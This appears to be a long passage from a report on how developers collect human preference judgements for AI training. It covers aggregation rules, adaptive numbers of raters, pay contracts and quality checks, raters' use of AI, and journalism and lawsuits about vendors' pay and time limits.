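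Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. Part of that advantage may come from having more data, because there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 responses. The amount of data may also explain the poor result for unanimous items, since raters disagreed on about 85% of responses. Comparing averaging with majority vote is fairer because both turn several ratings into one. Averaging did better, perhaps because it preserves information about how toxic raters found each response. If three people choose 2, 4 and 5, there is no majority, but their average still shows that they lean towards calling the response toxic.

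Majority vote barely improved on the first person's rating, although it used about three times as many ratings. This supports the theoretical argument for labelling each response once. If Ali and colleagues had wanted only one label per response, they could have collected the other two-thirds of the ratings on new responses.

The choice of rule for handling disagreement also affected toxicity more than some differences between raters did. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's, while the gap between keeping every rating and majority vote was 0.084. Lower toxicity doesn't necessarily mean a model reflects its raters more accurately, because a rule could reduce toxicity more than most of them wanted.

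By contrast, Bertram and colleagues found that networks trained on handwritten digits learned faster from majority votes than from the same labels kept separate, and their best accuracy was similar or higher. Zhang and colleagues found little difference in how well reward models predicted choices, with 66% accuracy for majority labels and 65% for separate judgements on MultiPref.

Differences between the tasks explain much of this conflict. A vote on a digit, which has one right answer, removes errors and loses little else, but toxicity is a matter of degree, so a vote on it discards information. Preference datasets contain both kinds of item. A majority vote makes sense when one of two solutions to a mathematics problem is wrong, but when two poems are both acceptable, it only records which one most of the three annotators preferred.

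### Adaptive redundancy

A developer can start with one or two raters per item and add more where they seem useful, which is called adaptive redundancy.

Broukhim and colleagues measured how quickly extra raters improve reliability, the share of variation in ratings that comes from consistent differences between responses. If one rater has reliability R, the average of k raters has

reliability = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

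For text, R was 0.24. The formula gives 0.49 for three raters and 0.74 for nine. Going from one rater to three adds 0.25, and adding another 0.25 takes six more raters. Participants earned $12 an hour and spent an average of 79 seconds on each pair of text responses, so wages came to about $0.26 for one judgement and $2.37 for nine.

Broukhim and colleagues had an AI model score both responses to each prompt to decide which prompts needed extra raters. People tended to agree when the scores were far apart. A single rater chose the same response as the whole panel 76% to 78% of the time on the prompts with the widest gaps, but only 49% to 52% of the time, about chance, on those with the narrowest.

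They propose using two raters when the AI scores differ by more than 23 points out of 100 for text, or nine for audio, and three raters otherwise. This saves about 33% on the prompts that get two raters. If half of all prompts qualify, the developer saves about 17% overall, not counting the cost of the AI scores.

The rule relies on ratings from 1 to 100, which a developer can average. With plain choices, two raters are no more accurate than one. If each rater is independently correct with probability q and a coin flip settles disagreements, the chance of a correct label is q² + q(1 − q), which equals q. A developer that collects plain choices should therefore use one rater on the clear items, or buy a third judgement whenever the first two differ.

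Bertram and colleagues kept collecting labels for each image until a statistical test showed that the answers were not evenly spread. At 20% noise, this took an average of three labels per image, and the network reached 99.3% accuracy with less than a quarter of the labels that the best fixed number per image required. At 60% and 80% noise, a fixed number of labels per image worked better. The same test would be expensive for preference pairs, because two matching labels are enough to pass it with ten possible digits, but with only two responses at least four raters must all agree.

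A developer can get scores from an AI model before it places an order, so it can tell the vendor at the start how many people should judge each item. Rules that wait for raters' answers require a second round of work, and avoiding that round matters for on-policy data.

On items so close that raters are nearly guessing, however, extra judgements are worth the money only if the developer wants to measure the split or suspects that a careful majority would find a difference.

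The AI model can also give the worse response a much higher score. The raters in the audio and text study gave higher ratings to longer responses, especially in text. If the AI model has the same bias, it may make this mistake when the worse response is longer, and the rule will assign fewer people to check the item. A developer could test for this by sending a random sample of the supposedly clear items to experts.

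## Theory and experiments on paying and checking raters

Extra raters can outvote a careless judgement, while pay and checks help prevent one by giving the rater a reason to read both responses properly. The buyer receives only a choice between A and B and can't see how much thought went into it. Economists call this moral hazard. The rater makes the effort but the buyer gets most of the benefit, and a contract can reward only what both sides can observe.

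### Careful judgements and guesses

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe a rater by a single number, η (eta), the probability that the rater judges an item carefully. Otherwise the rater flips a coin. If p is the share of people who would choose response A after careful thought, then

P(rater picks A) = ηp + (1 − η)/2

If fully careful raters pick A 80% of the time, raters who are careful on half of the items and guess on the rest pick it 65% of the time. Guessing pulls every item towards an even split, so a reward model learns smaller score gaps. The buyer can't tell from the labels alone whether a rater was careless on clear items or careful on closer ones.

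Careless rating reduces the information in a dataset, measured as before by n(2q − 1)². If raters judge carefully a fraction η of the time and guess otherwise, the margin 2q − 1 is multiplied by η and the information by η². Judgements from raters who are careful 80% of the time therefore carry 64% as much information as fully careful ones. At $5 each, they provide the same information per dollar as fully careful judgements at $7.81.

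Liu and colleagues then give each side a payoff:

buyer's payoff = μ(η) − w

rater's payoff = G(w) − E(η)

Here w is the rater's pay for a fixed number of judgements. The value of the data to the buyer, μ(η), rises with the rater's care, η, but by less and less. The burden of effort on the rater, E(η), rises at least as steeply at high levels of care as at low ones. G(w) is the value of the pay to the rater. Each extra dollar adds less to it than the one before, so raters are risk-averse and would rather have a certain $100 than an even chance of $50 or $150. A rater accepts the job only if it beats the alternatives, and then chooses the level of care that gives the highest expected payoff.

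The benchmark is a buyer who can observe η directly and pay for exactly the level it wants. Even this buyer may not want perfect care. With the functions Liu and colleagues use in their main simulation, the ideal is care on about 94% of items, because care on the rest would cost more in pay than it adds in value.

### Bonuses and linear pay

In practice, a buyer has to base pay on the results of n checks. A bonus contract pays a base amount plus a fixed bonus if the rater passes the test as a whole. A linear contract raises pay in proportion to the share of checks the rater passes.

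The table gives an illustrative case with 100 checks. A careful judgement always passes and a guess passes half the time. The linear contract pays $1 for each pass. The bonus contract pays $50, plus another $50 if the rater passes at least 90 checks.

| Items judged carefully | Average checks passed | Expected linear pay | Chance of the bonus | Expected pay with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 85 | $85 | 10% | $55 |
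| 80% | 90 | $90 | 58% | $79 |
| 90% | 95 | $95 | 99% | $99 |
| 100% | 100 | $100 | 100% | $100 |

Under linear pay, a rater earns $5 more for every ten percentage points of care. The bonus adds $20 for going from 80% to 90%, but less than $1 for going from 90% to 100%. A rater who is comfortably above the threshold can therefore take less care until the risk of missing the bonus starts to matter. Near the threshold, who gets the bonus depends on luck, and risk-averse raters need extra money to accept that uncertainty.

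Liu and colleagues measure how far the buyer's payoff falls short of the benchmark as the number of checks grows:

shortfall with a bonus ∝ 1 / √(I × n × log n)

shortfall with linear pay ∝ 1 / (I × n)

The Fisher information of one check, I, measures how much the check's result reveals about a small change in η. Doubling the number of checks halves the shortfall under linear pay, but halving it under a bonus takes more than three times as many checks, for example about 320 instead of 100. Liu and colleagues also proved that no other contract can shrink the shortfall at a faster rate than linear pay. These rates leave out constants, so they don't show which contract is better when a buyer can afford only a few checks.

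The result assumes that raters can vary their effort continuously and dislike risk. If they could choose only among a few fixed levels of effort, the shortfall from a bonus would shrink exponentially, because the buyer would only have to tell those levels apart. If they didn't mind risk, a suitable linear contract would reach the benchmark with a single check. Both assumptions fit someone who relies on this income and can be slightly more or less careful from one item to the next.

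### What each kind of check reveals

Checks differ greatly in how much they reveal. When an expert judges the same item as the rater, the chance that the two agree is

P(agree) = (1 + cη)/2

where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½) over the items, and pₑ is the chance that the expert picks A. Suppose both would pick A 80% of the time. Then c is 0.36, and even a fully careful rater agrees with the expert only 68% of the time. A rater who guesses on everything agrees 50% of the time.

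Liu and colleagues propose self-consistency checks instead, in which the same rater unknowingly judges some items twice. The chance of giving the same answer both times is

P(same answer) = (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2

where δ/2 is the chance that a careful rater's two answers differ. Gold questions work similarly if nearly every careful person gives the known answer. The next table estimates how many checks a buyer needs to tell a fully careful rater from one who guesses on a fifth of the items, with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction.

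| Check | Pass rate, fully careful | Pass rate, careful on 80% | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, items that split people 80 to 20 | 68% | 64% | About 1,900 |
| Expert, items that split people 95 to 5 | 91% | 82% | About 190 |
| Repeated items, 1% of careful answers change | 99% | 89% | About 60 |
| Gold questions, 99% of careful answers correct | 99% | 89% | About 60 |

Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with real data. On three of four public preference datasets, even an ideal test, given p for every item, would need 100 to 500 inspected items per rater. It would need far fewer on the fourth, in which one response was usually clearly better. If a rater produces 1,000 judgements a week, an expert would have to inspect several hundred of them. Liu and colleagues point out that an expert with that much time could label the items directly, but someone would then have to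 check the expert's labels.

Repeating 60 items takes only 60 extra judgements, or $300 at $5 each. For a rater who does 1,000 judgements a week, that adds 6% to the bill. In the 80-to-20 case, a repeated item is more informative than an expert's check as long as careful raters change their answers less than 32% of the time.

But the method catches only random carelessness, the kind in the model. A rater who always picks the longer response will pick it again the second time, and the raters who favoured copied summaries in OpenAI's 2019 project would also repeat their choices. Liu and colleagues also assume that careful raters are equally consistent on all items, but people are more likely to change their minds on close ones. A careless rater could also pass by remembering their first answers or writing them down.

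### How agreement checks penalise minority views

In the formula for expert checks, c is negative on an item when the rater and the expert tend to prefer different responses. If the expert would pick A 80% of the time and the rater would pick it 20% of the time, they agree in 32% of cases when the rater judges carefully and in 50% when the rater guesses, so careful judgement lowers the rater's score.

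Suppose an expert picks the majority's choice on every item in a batch. One rater is careful but firmly prefers the other response on 30% of the items. A second rater shares all the expert's preferences but guesses on 60% of the items. Both agree with the expert 70% of the time, so they earn the same amount if pay rises linearly with agreement, and both will usually miss a bonus that requires 80% agreement. Either could earn more by predicting the expert's choice than by reporting a personal preference.

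An experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk suggests that raters respond to this incentive. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 ways of motivating workers and found that they were most accurate when their pay depended on how well they anticipated other workers' answers. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), workers in the control group got 2.08 answers right on average. A penalty for disagreeing with other workers and a scheme called the Bayesian Truth Serum each raised that average by almost half an answer. Purely social appeals had no measurable effect.

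These questions had right answers, so predicting what other raters would say was nearly the same as being correct. For a choice between two poems, the same penalty would give raters a financial reason to hide unusual tastes. The dataset would then show high agreement, and the developer would learn little from it about how much users differ. Self-consistency checks avoid this problem because they compare each rater's answers only with that rater's own earlier answers.

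Developers face the same difficulty with unpaid users, such as the people ChatGPT occasionally asks to choose between two responses. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, note that a developer can't hide gold questions in a user's own conversations or ask the user to repeat a choice. They suggest generating the two responses with a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users might prefer the stronger model's response 70% of the time, while someone who clicks at random would choose it 50% of the time. At those rates, telling a fully attentive user from a random clicker takes about 60 choices with the 5% error rates used above. However, a user who sincerely likes the weaker model's style would look inattentive.

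### Gold questions on Prolific

Much of the same team tested gold questions on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that good gold questions need a clear answer and must look like ordinary items. Raters who can recognise gold questions can save their effort for them. The paper recommends using from a few tens to a hundred gold questions.

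Liu and colleagues find candidate check questions cheaply by using an existing reward model and keeping the items on which it is most confident. In most of their six datasets, the model matched the recorded human choice on more than 90% of the tenth of items where its confidence was highest. Experts can then remove bad questions. This method selects easy items, so a rater may pass them all and still be careless with hard ones or unable to judge them.

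In the experiment, 90 people each judged which of two responses was safer on nine items, two of them gold questions. Half saw ordinary-looking gold questions, and the other half saw the same two questions with an added instruction to pick a particular response. Everyone could earn a bonus of half the base payment by getting both gold questions right. The table shows accuracy on the other seven items.

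| Type of gold question | Passed both | Failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary item | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| States which response to pick | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who passed did better than those who failed in both groups, and the gap was 4.1 points larger when the questions looked ordinary. But with seven items per person, chance alone would typically move that figure by about five points, even if half of each group had passed. Two gold questions are also a weak filter, since a quarter of pure guessers would get both right.

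The experiment shows that gold questions can help a buyer decide whose work to keep. It doesn't show whether a bonus makes people more careful, because every participant could earn the bonus. The seven other items had also been easy for a reward model, so the finding about gold questions may not hold for closer comparisons.

### Pay, accuracy and volume

Other experiments varied the pay. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) tried to explain why earlier studies disagreed. In the best known of these, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found in 2009 that higher pay on Mechanical Turk led people to complete more tasks but not to do them better. People who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than people who earned less. But paying by quota produced better work for less money than paying an equivalent rate per piece.

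Ho and colleagues first asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to find spelling mistakes in articles containing 20 inserted errors. All workers received $0.50. Some could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the errors that other workers found, while others received the extra $1 unconditionally. Both groups found an average of 1.3 more errors than workers with no bonus, but total payment averaged $0.97 per worker with the conditional bonus and $1.50 with the unconditional one.

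The effect of the unconditional payment seems to contradict Mason and Watts, but Ho and colleagues explain it by what workers expect. On Mechanical Turk, a customer can reject poor work, which leaves the worker unpaid and damages their record. Workers who don't know how good their work has to be may try harder when they have more money to lose. Consistent with this, workers found 1.5 fewer errors when Ho and colleagues promised to pay the $0.50 to anyone who found at least one.

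The size of the bonus also mattered. A $0.05 bonus had little or no effect, and across the range of bonuses, each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more errors found. Shaw, Horton and Chen tested bonuses of only $0.03 on top of $0.30, which may explain why most of them did little.

Ho and colleagues then tried a $1 bonus on other tasks.

| Task | Did people who spent longer do better? | Effect of the performance bonus |
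|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling errors | Yes, 0.42 more errors per minute | 1.3 more errors found |
| Spotting differences between images | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | Better than all the other payment schemes |
| Transcribing handwriting | No | No significant effect, with accuracy already at 95% |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No | No significant effect, with accuracy around 75% |

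Bonuses helped only on tasks where people who took longer did better. For example, an extra dollar didn't help workers who couldn't understand an accent. Ho and colleagues recommend running a small pilot at fixed pay to check whether slower workers produce better results before paying for performance.

A preference dataset probably contains some tasks where extra effort helps and others where it makes little difference. Taking more time should help a rater who has to check a date or run some code. It may do little for a choice between a formal and a friendly tone, or for a medical question that the rater doesn't understand. Higher pay could still improve judgements on the medical question by attracting a doctor, but that is a different effect from making the same person try harder. Ho and colleagues avoided that effect in their pay experiments by randomly assigning workers to payment schemes.

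The careful-or-guessing model can be used to calculate how much a raise must improve raters' work to justify its cost. Suppose a developer gives raters another $1 per judgement, which raises the price from $5 to $6. A budget of $500,000 then pays for 83,333 judgements instead of 100,000. For the smaller dataset to contain as much information, η² has to rise by 20%. If raters were careful on 80% of items before, they must now be careful on about 88%. Doubling the price from that starting point could not be worthwhile, because η² would have to double and even perfect care would raise it by only 56%.

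### Raters who use AI

Raters can also save effort by using a language model. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% had used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) found a rate of around 30% on another summarisation task. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that rate by about half.

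More recent figures rely on what people report. Stanford's Graduate School of Business describes a survey of around 800 Prolific participants in which nearly a third said they had used language models for some of their survey work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers through crowdsourcing. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years of experience, so some less experienced researchers may have missed them. Six of the 44 had kept such answers in their data without special treatment.

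All these figures concern written text. They don't measure how many people use AI to choose between two responses, which leaves less evidence because the rater only clicks. Prolific reports in *Authenticity checks* that its test for AI use is right in 98.7% of the cases it flags and wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine answers. But the test looks for behaviour such as pasting text and switching tabs, and Prolific says in *Introducing authenticity checks* that it works only on free-text questions. In February 2026 the company launched another check, aimed at AI agents that pose as participants.

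AI use also weakens the checks described above, so a developer may pay human rates for AI feedback. A rater who gives both responses to a chatbot will probably get the same answer if the item comes up again, and will do well on gold questions that a reward model selected for being easy.

Some projects openly let annotators use AI. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* could consult search engines and leading chatbots, and the team had language models check items with objective answers in advance. That may improve accuracy on factual questions, but AI suggestions can also change people's opinions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gave annotators suggested labels on subjective tasks. Their agreement score with GPT was on average 0.32 higher than that of unassisted annotators, and a similar test with Llama found an increase of 0.35. One label for people's motives became nearly five times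 as common. A reward model trained on such data would learn partly from the AI's preferences, and a test set labeled the same way would not reveal this.

Automated checking may also tempt raters to work less carefully. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports an online experiment in which some workers were told that an AI would evaluate their work and others that a human would. Those told to expect an AI produced more, but the quality was lower for a given quantity, whether people or language models graded it. They also used outside tools more, including language models, but this did not appear to explain the lower quality. Vendors that replace human reviewers with AI, as Scale AI has begun to do, could therefore get more output from raters who take less care.

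A bonus for accuracy could have mixed effects, because it rewards both careful work and successful use of AI. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, have registered a trial to separate these effects. They plan to recruit about 3,000 people on Prolific and vary base pay, bonuses, technical barriers and penalties for AI use. The tasks include data labelling. The trial is due to run until the end of 2026.

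### From online experiments to vendors

The tasks in Ho and colleagues' image experiment took about nine minutes on average, and most participants in such studies never work for the same researcher again. A vendor's raters may do similar work for months. They have usually passed a screening test, and the threat of losing the job can matter more to them than any bonus. People may also react differently to pay in longer jobs. Ho and colleagues cite a study on oDesk, a marketplace for larger tasks, in which people hired at $3 an hour worked better after an unexpected raise to $4 than people promised $4 from the start. An unexpected bonus had no such advantage in Ho and colleagues' own experiment.

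The model in *How Humans Help LLMs* also leaves out speed, because it fixes the number of judgements. Suppose a careful judgement takes six minutes, a guess takes one minute, and the vendor pays $3 for either. A careful rater earns $30 an hour, while one who guesses on half the items earns about $51. If 5% of items are gold questions that careful raters get right 99% of the time, the vendor would have to deduct about $100 for each wrong answer to remove the advantage of guessing. No rater would accept such a fine on a $3 task, which helps explain why vendors dismiss people who fail gold questions. Dismissal costs the rater future income, so it deters guessing best when the job pays better than the alternatives and the rater expects it to last.

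Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, unless the vendor adds a throughput target. It also gives raters no financial reason to be careful beyond keeping the job.

In the theory, the buyer pays the rater directly, but a developer usually contracts with a vendor, which sets the raters' pay and runs most of the checks. The vendor gains from more careful work only if the developer can detect the difference and will pay more for careful work or switch vendors over careless work. If the developer accepts nearly everything, the vendor has little reason to spend its margin on bonuses, even if they would greatly improve the raters' work.

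## Reporting and legal records on raters' pay and time limits

Vendors set raters' pay and deadlines and publish little about either. Most of what outsiders know comes from raters who talked to journalists, answered surveys or sued. Besides comparing responses, many of these raters check facts, write prompts and draft rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a model's answers. Their accounts describe how vendors produce training data in general, and only occasionally how vendors collect preference judgements.

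### Who gives these accounts

For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers from April to July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. AWU-CWA is a union for people who work for Google's parent company, Alphabet, or its contractors. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. The two organisations found them through social media and worker networks. On their recruitment page, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, they wrote that the results would support groups "working to build worker power". People with complaints had more reason to answer, so the survey's percentages don't describe raters as a whole.

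Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), an article for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. Most used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. Their contracts forbid them to name the client or describe the work in any detail, so a reader can't match a complaint to a particular dataset. Satisfied raters sign the same contracts and have less reason to risk breaking them. Even so, contractors for the vendor Mercor called the pay excellent in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), and Dzieza met a playwright making $10,000 a month.

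A legal complaint contains one side's allegations, and most cases settle or go to private arbitration before a court tests them. All this testimony can show that a practice exists, particularly when people at different vendors describe it independently, but not how common it is.

### The buyer's price and the rater's wage

The best-known case of low pay is OpenAI's contract with Sama, a vendor with workers in Kenya. A 2023 Time investigation, cited in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025), found that the workers earned less than $2 an hour. The workers identified violent and abusive content and did not compare responses, so their pay is weak evidence of what preference data costs.

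Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to 茄子's summary of The Information's report. About 91% came from developers of large AI models. If two-thirds of the total went to contractors, they received about $410 million of what clients paid. Mercor says around 30,000 people work on its platform each week, which would make the average payment about $525 a week. That could mean 25 hours at $21 or about five hours at $100, so the average is weak evidence of anyone's hourly rate.

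At that two-thirds share, a client pays about $31.50 for an hour of work by someone who earns $21. Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 46% in 2027 and 56% by 2030. A 46% margin leaves at most 54% of revenue for contractors, or about $17 of that $31.50. Mercor attributes the forecast to growth and a changing mix of business, so the company could reach 46% without cutting pay, for example by selling more products that need less human work.

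Staffing agencies can take a further share. GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, hires some directly and others through agencies. According to Fraizer, the agency workers earned about two-thirds as much as those hired directly, after the agency's cut. Google's payments to GlobalLogic are not public, but if GlobalLogic passed on two-thirds of its price, as Mercor does, and an agency kept a third of that, the rater would get 44 cents of each dollar Google paid. A developer that pays more to get more careful work therefore can't assume that raters will receive much of the money.

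Hourly wages also leave out unpaid time. Respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for waiting. A worker paid $15 an hour for 29 hours who also waited eight hours without pay would earn $11.76 per hour at the computer. Vendors did not pay 53% of respondents for qualification tests or 26% for training. Among independent contractors, 56% were not paid for training.

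An earlier study that TIME covered found a similar problem on five online platforms. The 250 workers in the study spent 26.8% of their time on unpaid tasks and earned an average of $2.15 an hour counting that time.

### Google's raters at Appen, Accenture and GlobalLogic

In 2023, Bloomberg interviewed workers at the vendors Appen and Accenture who reviewed answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Some earned as little as $14 an hour and described working very fast, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

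GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, started recruiting "super raters" for Google's AI products the same year. Most have a master's degree or a doctorate. Fraizer reports that by 2025 they earned $20 an hour or more, while generalists doing the same kind of work started at $16. Higher qualifications don't always lead to different work at other vendors either. AWU-CWA and TechEquity cite a worker with a PhD, at an unnamed employer, who said recruiters had wanted experts in biology but people without advanced degrees were now doing the same work. A developer that pays extra for experts therefore needs to check which items they judge.

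Several survey respondents worked on Google projects through Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's staffing agencies. One checked facts all day, was closely monitored, and had five minutes per task. Another recalled a meeting at which the head of Google rating projects told staff, "You better get your times down or you won’t have a job". He said this was because they had not yet secured the project. This is only one anonymous recollection, but in it, competition for a contract led directly to pressure on raters to work faster.

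GlobalLogic also expected 97% accuracy. A rater in Texas said the written guidelines didn't cover the range of responses that came up each day. Like Scale AI's 97% acceptance rate, this target is realistic only for tasks with clear answers, because careful people often disagree about preferences.

Google had encouraged raters to skip items on specialised subjects when they lacked critical expertise. In late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. This gets more items rated, but a rater who understands the style of a medical answer and not its content may reward the style.

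In January 2025, union members circulated a pay survey on GlobalLogic's internal chat channels. Two weeks later the company banned using those channels during working hours. It then fired two organisers, Ricardo Levario and Michael Bailey, and both complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces the right to organise. Fortune (2025) reported on a complaint that accused GlobalLogic of illegally silencing workers about pay. The company also laid off hundreds of raters in early 2025. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer, and Google replied that Hitachi, as the employer, is responsible for working conditions.

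The restrictions on talking may also have affected the data. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic's content moderators are no longer allowed to ask each other too many questions. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, by contrast, raters could ask researchers about unclear cases in a shared chat room.

A related case now before the courts tests Google's position that only the vendor is the employer. In *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC* (2026), the NLRB treated Google as a joint employer of writers and analysts at Accenture and ordered it to bargain with their union. Google and the union have both asked appeals courts to review the decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Tries for Circuit Lottery Win in NLRB Joint Employer Case* (2026). The case doesn't cover raters, but if courts applied the same reasoning to them, developers would have to negotiate over pay and workloads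 that they now leave to vendors.

### Scale AI's Outlier

Outlier is Scale AI's platform for freelancers who write, compare and grade responses. Steve McKinney, a former worker, sued Scale AI in December 2024. He alleged that the company promised $25 to $40 an hour, then used an algorithm to reduce or deny pay when a project exceeded its time limit, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). McKinney also alleged that software took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, and that Scale AI moved people to lower-paying projects without notice.

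A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about similar rules. Some tasks had a five-minute target but required workers to read and grade an essay. Others had a maximum time, such as an hour, after which the task expired and the worker received no pay. On one project, workers had two hours to make a model misbehave and lost the whole payment if they failed.

An expiring task puts more pressure on a rater than a cap on paid time does. Suppose a task pays $25 for up to an hour and a careful rater needs 70 minutes. With a cap, the rater still gets $25, or about $21 an hour. If the task expires after an hour, the rater gets nothing for careful work, so after 55 minutes the only way to get the $25 is to submit a hasty answer.

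One case does involve preference judgements. A worker in India spent about five hours a day for three days comparing pairs of answers on Outlier, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. Outlier then suspended the worker's account and didn't pay. It did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions, so its reason for the suspension is unknown.

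In Fast Company Middle East's *How Scale became the go-to company for AI training*, Outlier's general manager, Xiaote Zhu, said the company had paid hundreds of millions of dollars to tens of thousands of people in roughly a year, and that any fast-growing platform runs into such problems. Outlier had begun showing pay rates during tasks and was resolving 90% of questions about pay within three days. The article also quotes Gabriela Sanders, a former school employee who works on Outlier about 40 hours a week and values the flexible schedule. Respondents to the 2025 survey still complained, though former workers may have been describing the platform before these changes.

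Scale AI agreed to settle McKinney's case for $12.5 million, and a San Francisco court has given preliminary approval. The settlement covers Californians who worked for Scale AI between December 2020 and February 2026, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers in such disputes. Scale AI denies liability, so the settlement does not confirm the screenshots or the pay cuts.

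The legal question was whether the workers were really employees. California employees are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime and breaks, so a vendor would have to pay at least the minimum wage for time worked beyond its time limit. The vendor would then have to absorb the cost of a slow, careful judgement or charge the developer more.

### Mercor's projects in 2025 and 2026

Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that as a project went on, the demands rose, the time allowed shrank and the pay fell. A retail expert was writing business-dashboard requests that a model would fail to carry out, and her target time per task dropped from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Another worker, Katya, moved to a project nearly identical to an earlier one, but she now had to find prompts the model failed on as well as write rubrics, in the same time and for $8 an hour less.

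The pay cut that affected the most people in Dzieza's article came in November 2025, when Mercor ended a project for Meta on which about 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos at $21 an hour. Mercor soon invited them to do the same job under a new name for $16 an hour. It is unknown whether Meta also paid less. If Meta paid $31.50 an hour both before and after the change, the workers' share would have dropped from 67% to 51%.

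People in the industry told Dzieza that pay cuts and pressure to work faster stem partly from how developers order data. They said a developer orders a batch, pauses the project while it tests the effect on its model, and then asks for something slightly different. If the new instructions take longer to follow, the vendor's quoted price no longer covers the work, so the vendor cuts pay or pushes workers to go faster. At a fixed hourly wage, reducing a task from eight hours to three and a half cuts its labour cost by 56%.

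These pauses come without warning. Mercor stopped Katya's first project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Lambert's description of weekly batches shows why developers want to check data before they buy more, but each check can leave raters without work and unsure when it will resume.

Mercor used a program called Insightful to track working time to the second and monitor what people did on their computers. Workers could lose pay for time the software classed as unproductive. Chris, a television producer, noticed that people who admitted in the project's chat to exceeding a target were sometimes gone the next day. He began switching Insightful off while he read instructions, and worked unpaid whenever he went over a target.

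Unpaid work of this kind can also mislead the vendor. For example, if a task with a 45-minute target takes 60 minutes and raters do the last 15 off the clock, Mercor's records will show that everyone meets the target. A manager who relies on those records could then cut the target again. Dzieza doesn't report how Mercor sets its targets, so this is a risk, not an established cause of the cuts.

Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that project-based work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change. She said many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. Data companies defend monitoring software as a way to record hours accurately and stop workers from using AI.

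By March 2026, workers had filed three class actions accusing Mercor of misclassifying employees as contractors. Another followed in Texas in May, and in June Mercor asked the judge to send it to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Arbitration is usually private, so less information about working conditions would enter the public record.

A separate group of at least seven class actions followed a data breach that allegedly exposed recorded job interviews and screenshots of contractors' computers, according to Law in Action. The plaintiffs say Mercor shared its monitoring data with clients. In a statement to The Wall Street Journal that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces, Mercor said it strongly disputed the "speculative claims" in the suits. Meta suspended its work with Mercor over the breach and had not resumed it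 by July 2026.

### From working conditions to labels

Raters have described many of these conditions in detail but have rarely said how the conditions affected a choice between two responses. The table separates what raters reported from what a reader has to infer.

| Condition | Documented | Inferred effect on preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Pay stops at the time limit | A Telus rater got five minutes' pay for a ten-minute video review and felt forced to rush | Raters skim and pick the response that looks more thorough |
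| Estimated times are too short | More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally, and 33% did so frequently every week | Hard items go to less careful raters |
| Quality rules are unclear | 50% called the standards for keeping their job somewhat unclear, and 36% very unclear | Raters guess what a reviewer would choose |
| Targets shrink | Mercor's retail expert asked chatbots to help write prompts and disguise the result | Raters let a chatbot choose |
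| Vendors suspend raters suddenly | 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid meanwhile | Raters see less benefit in being careful |

A five-minute limit makes skimming plausible. At 240 words a minute, reading two 500-word responses takes just over four minutes, which leaves less than a minute to read the prompt, check any facts and decide. A rater in a hurry may rely on length and formatting, which take only a glance to judge. The closest documented case is OpenAI's 2019 project, whose researchers inferred that raters preferred copied summaries because copies were quick to approve.

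Reviewers may also encourage people to write more. An April 2026 suit against Mercor alleges that reviewers criticised work as too short and vague, according to Law in Action. Such criticism would affect comparisons only if raters then applied the same standard to a model's responses.

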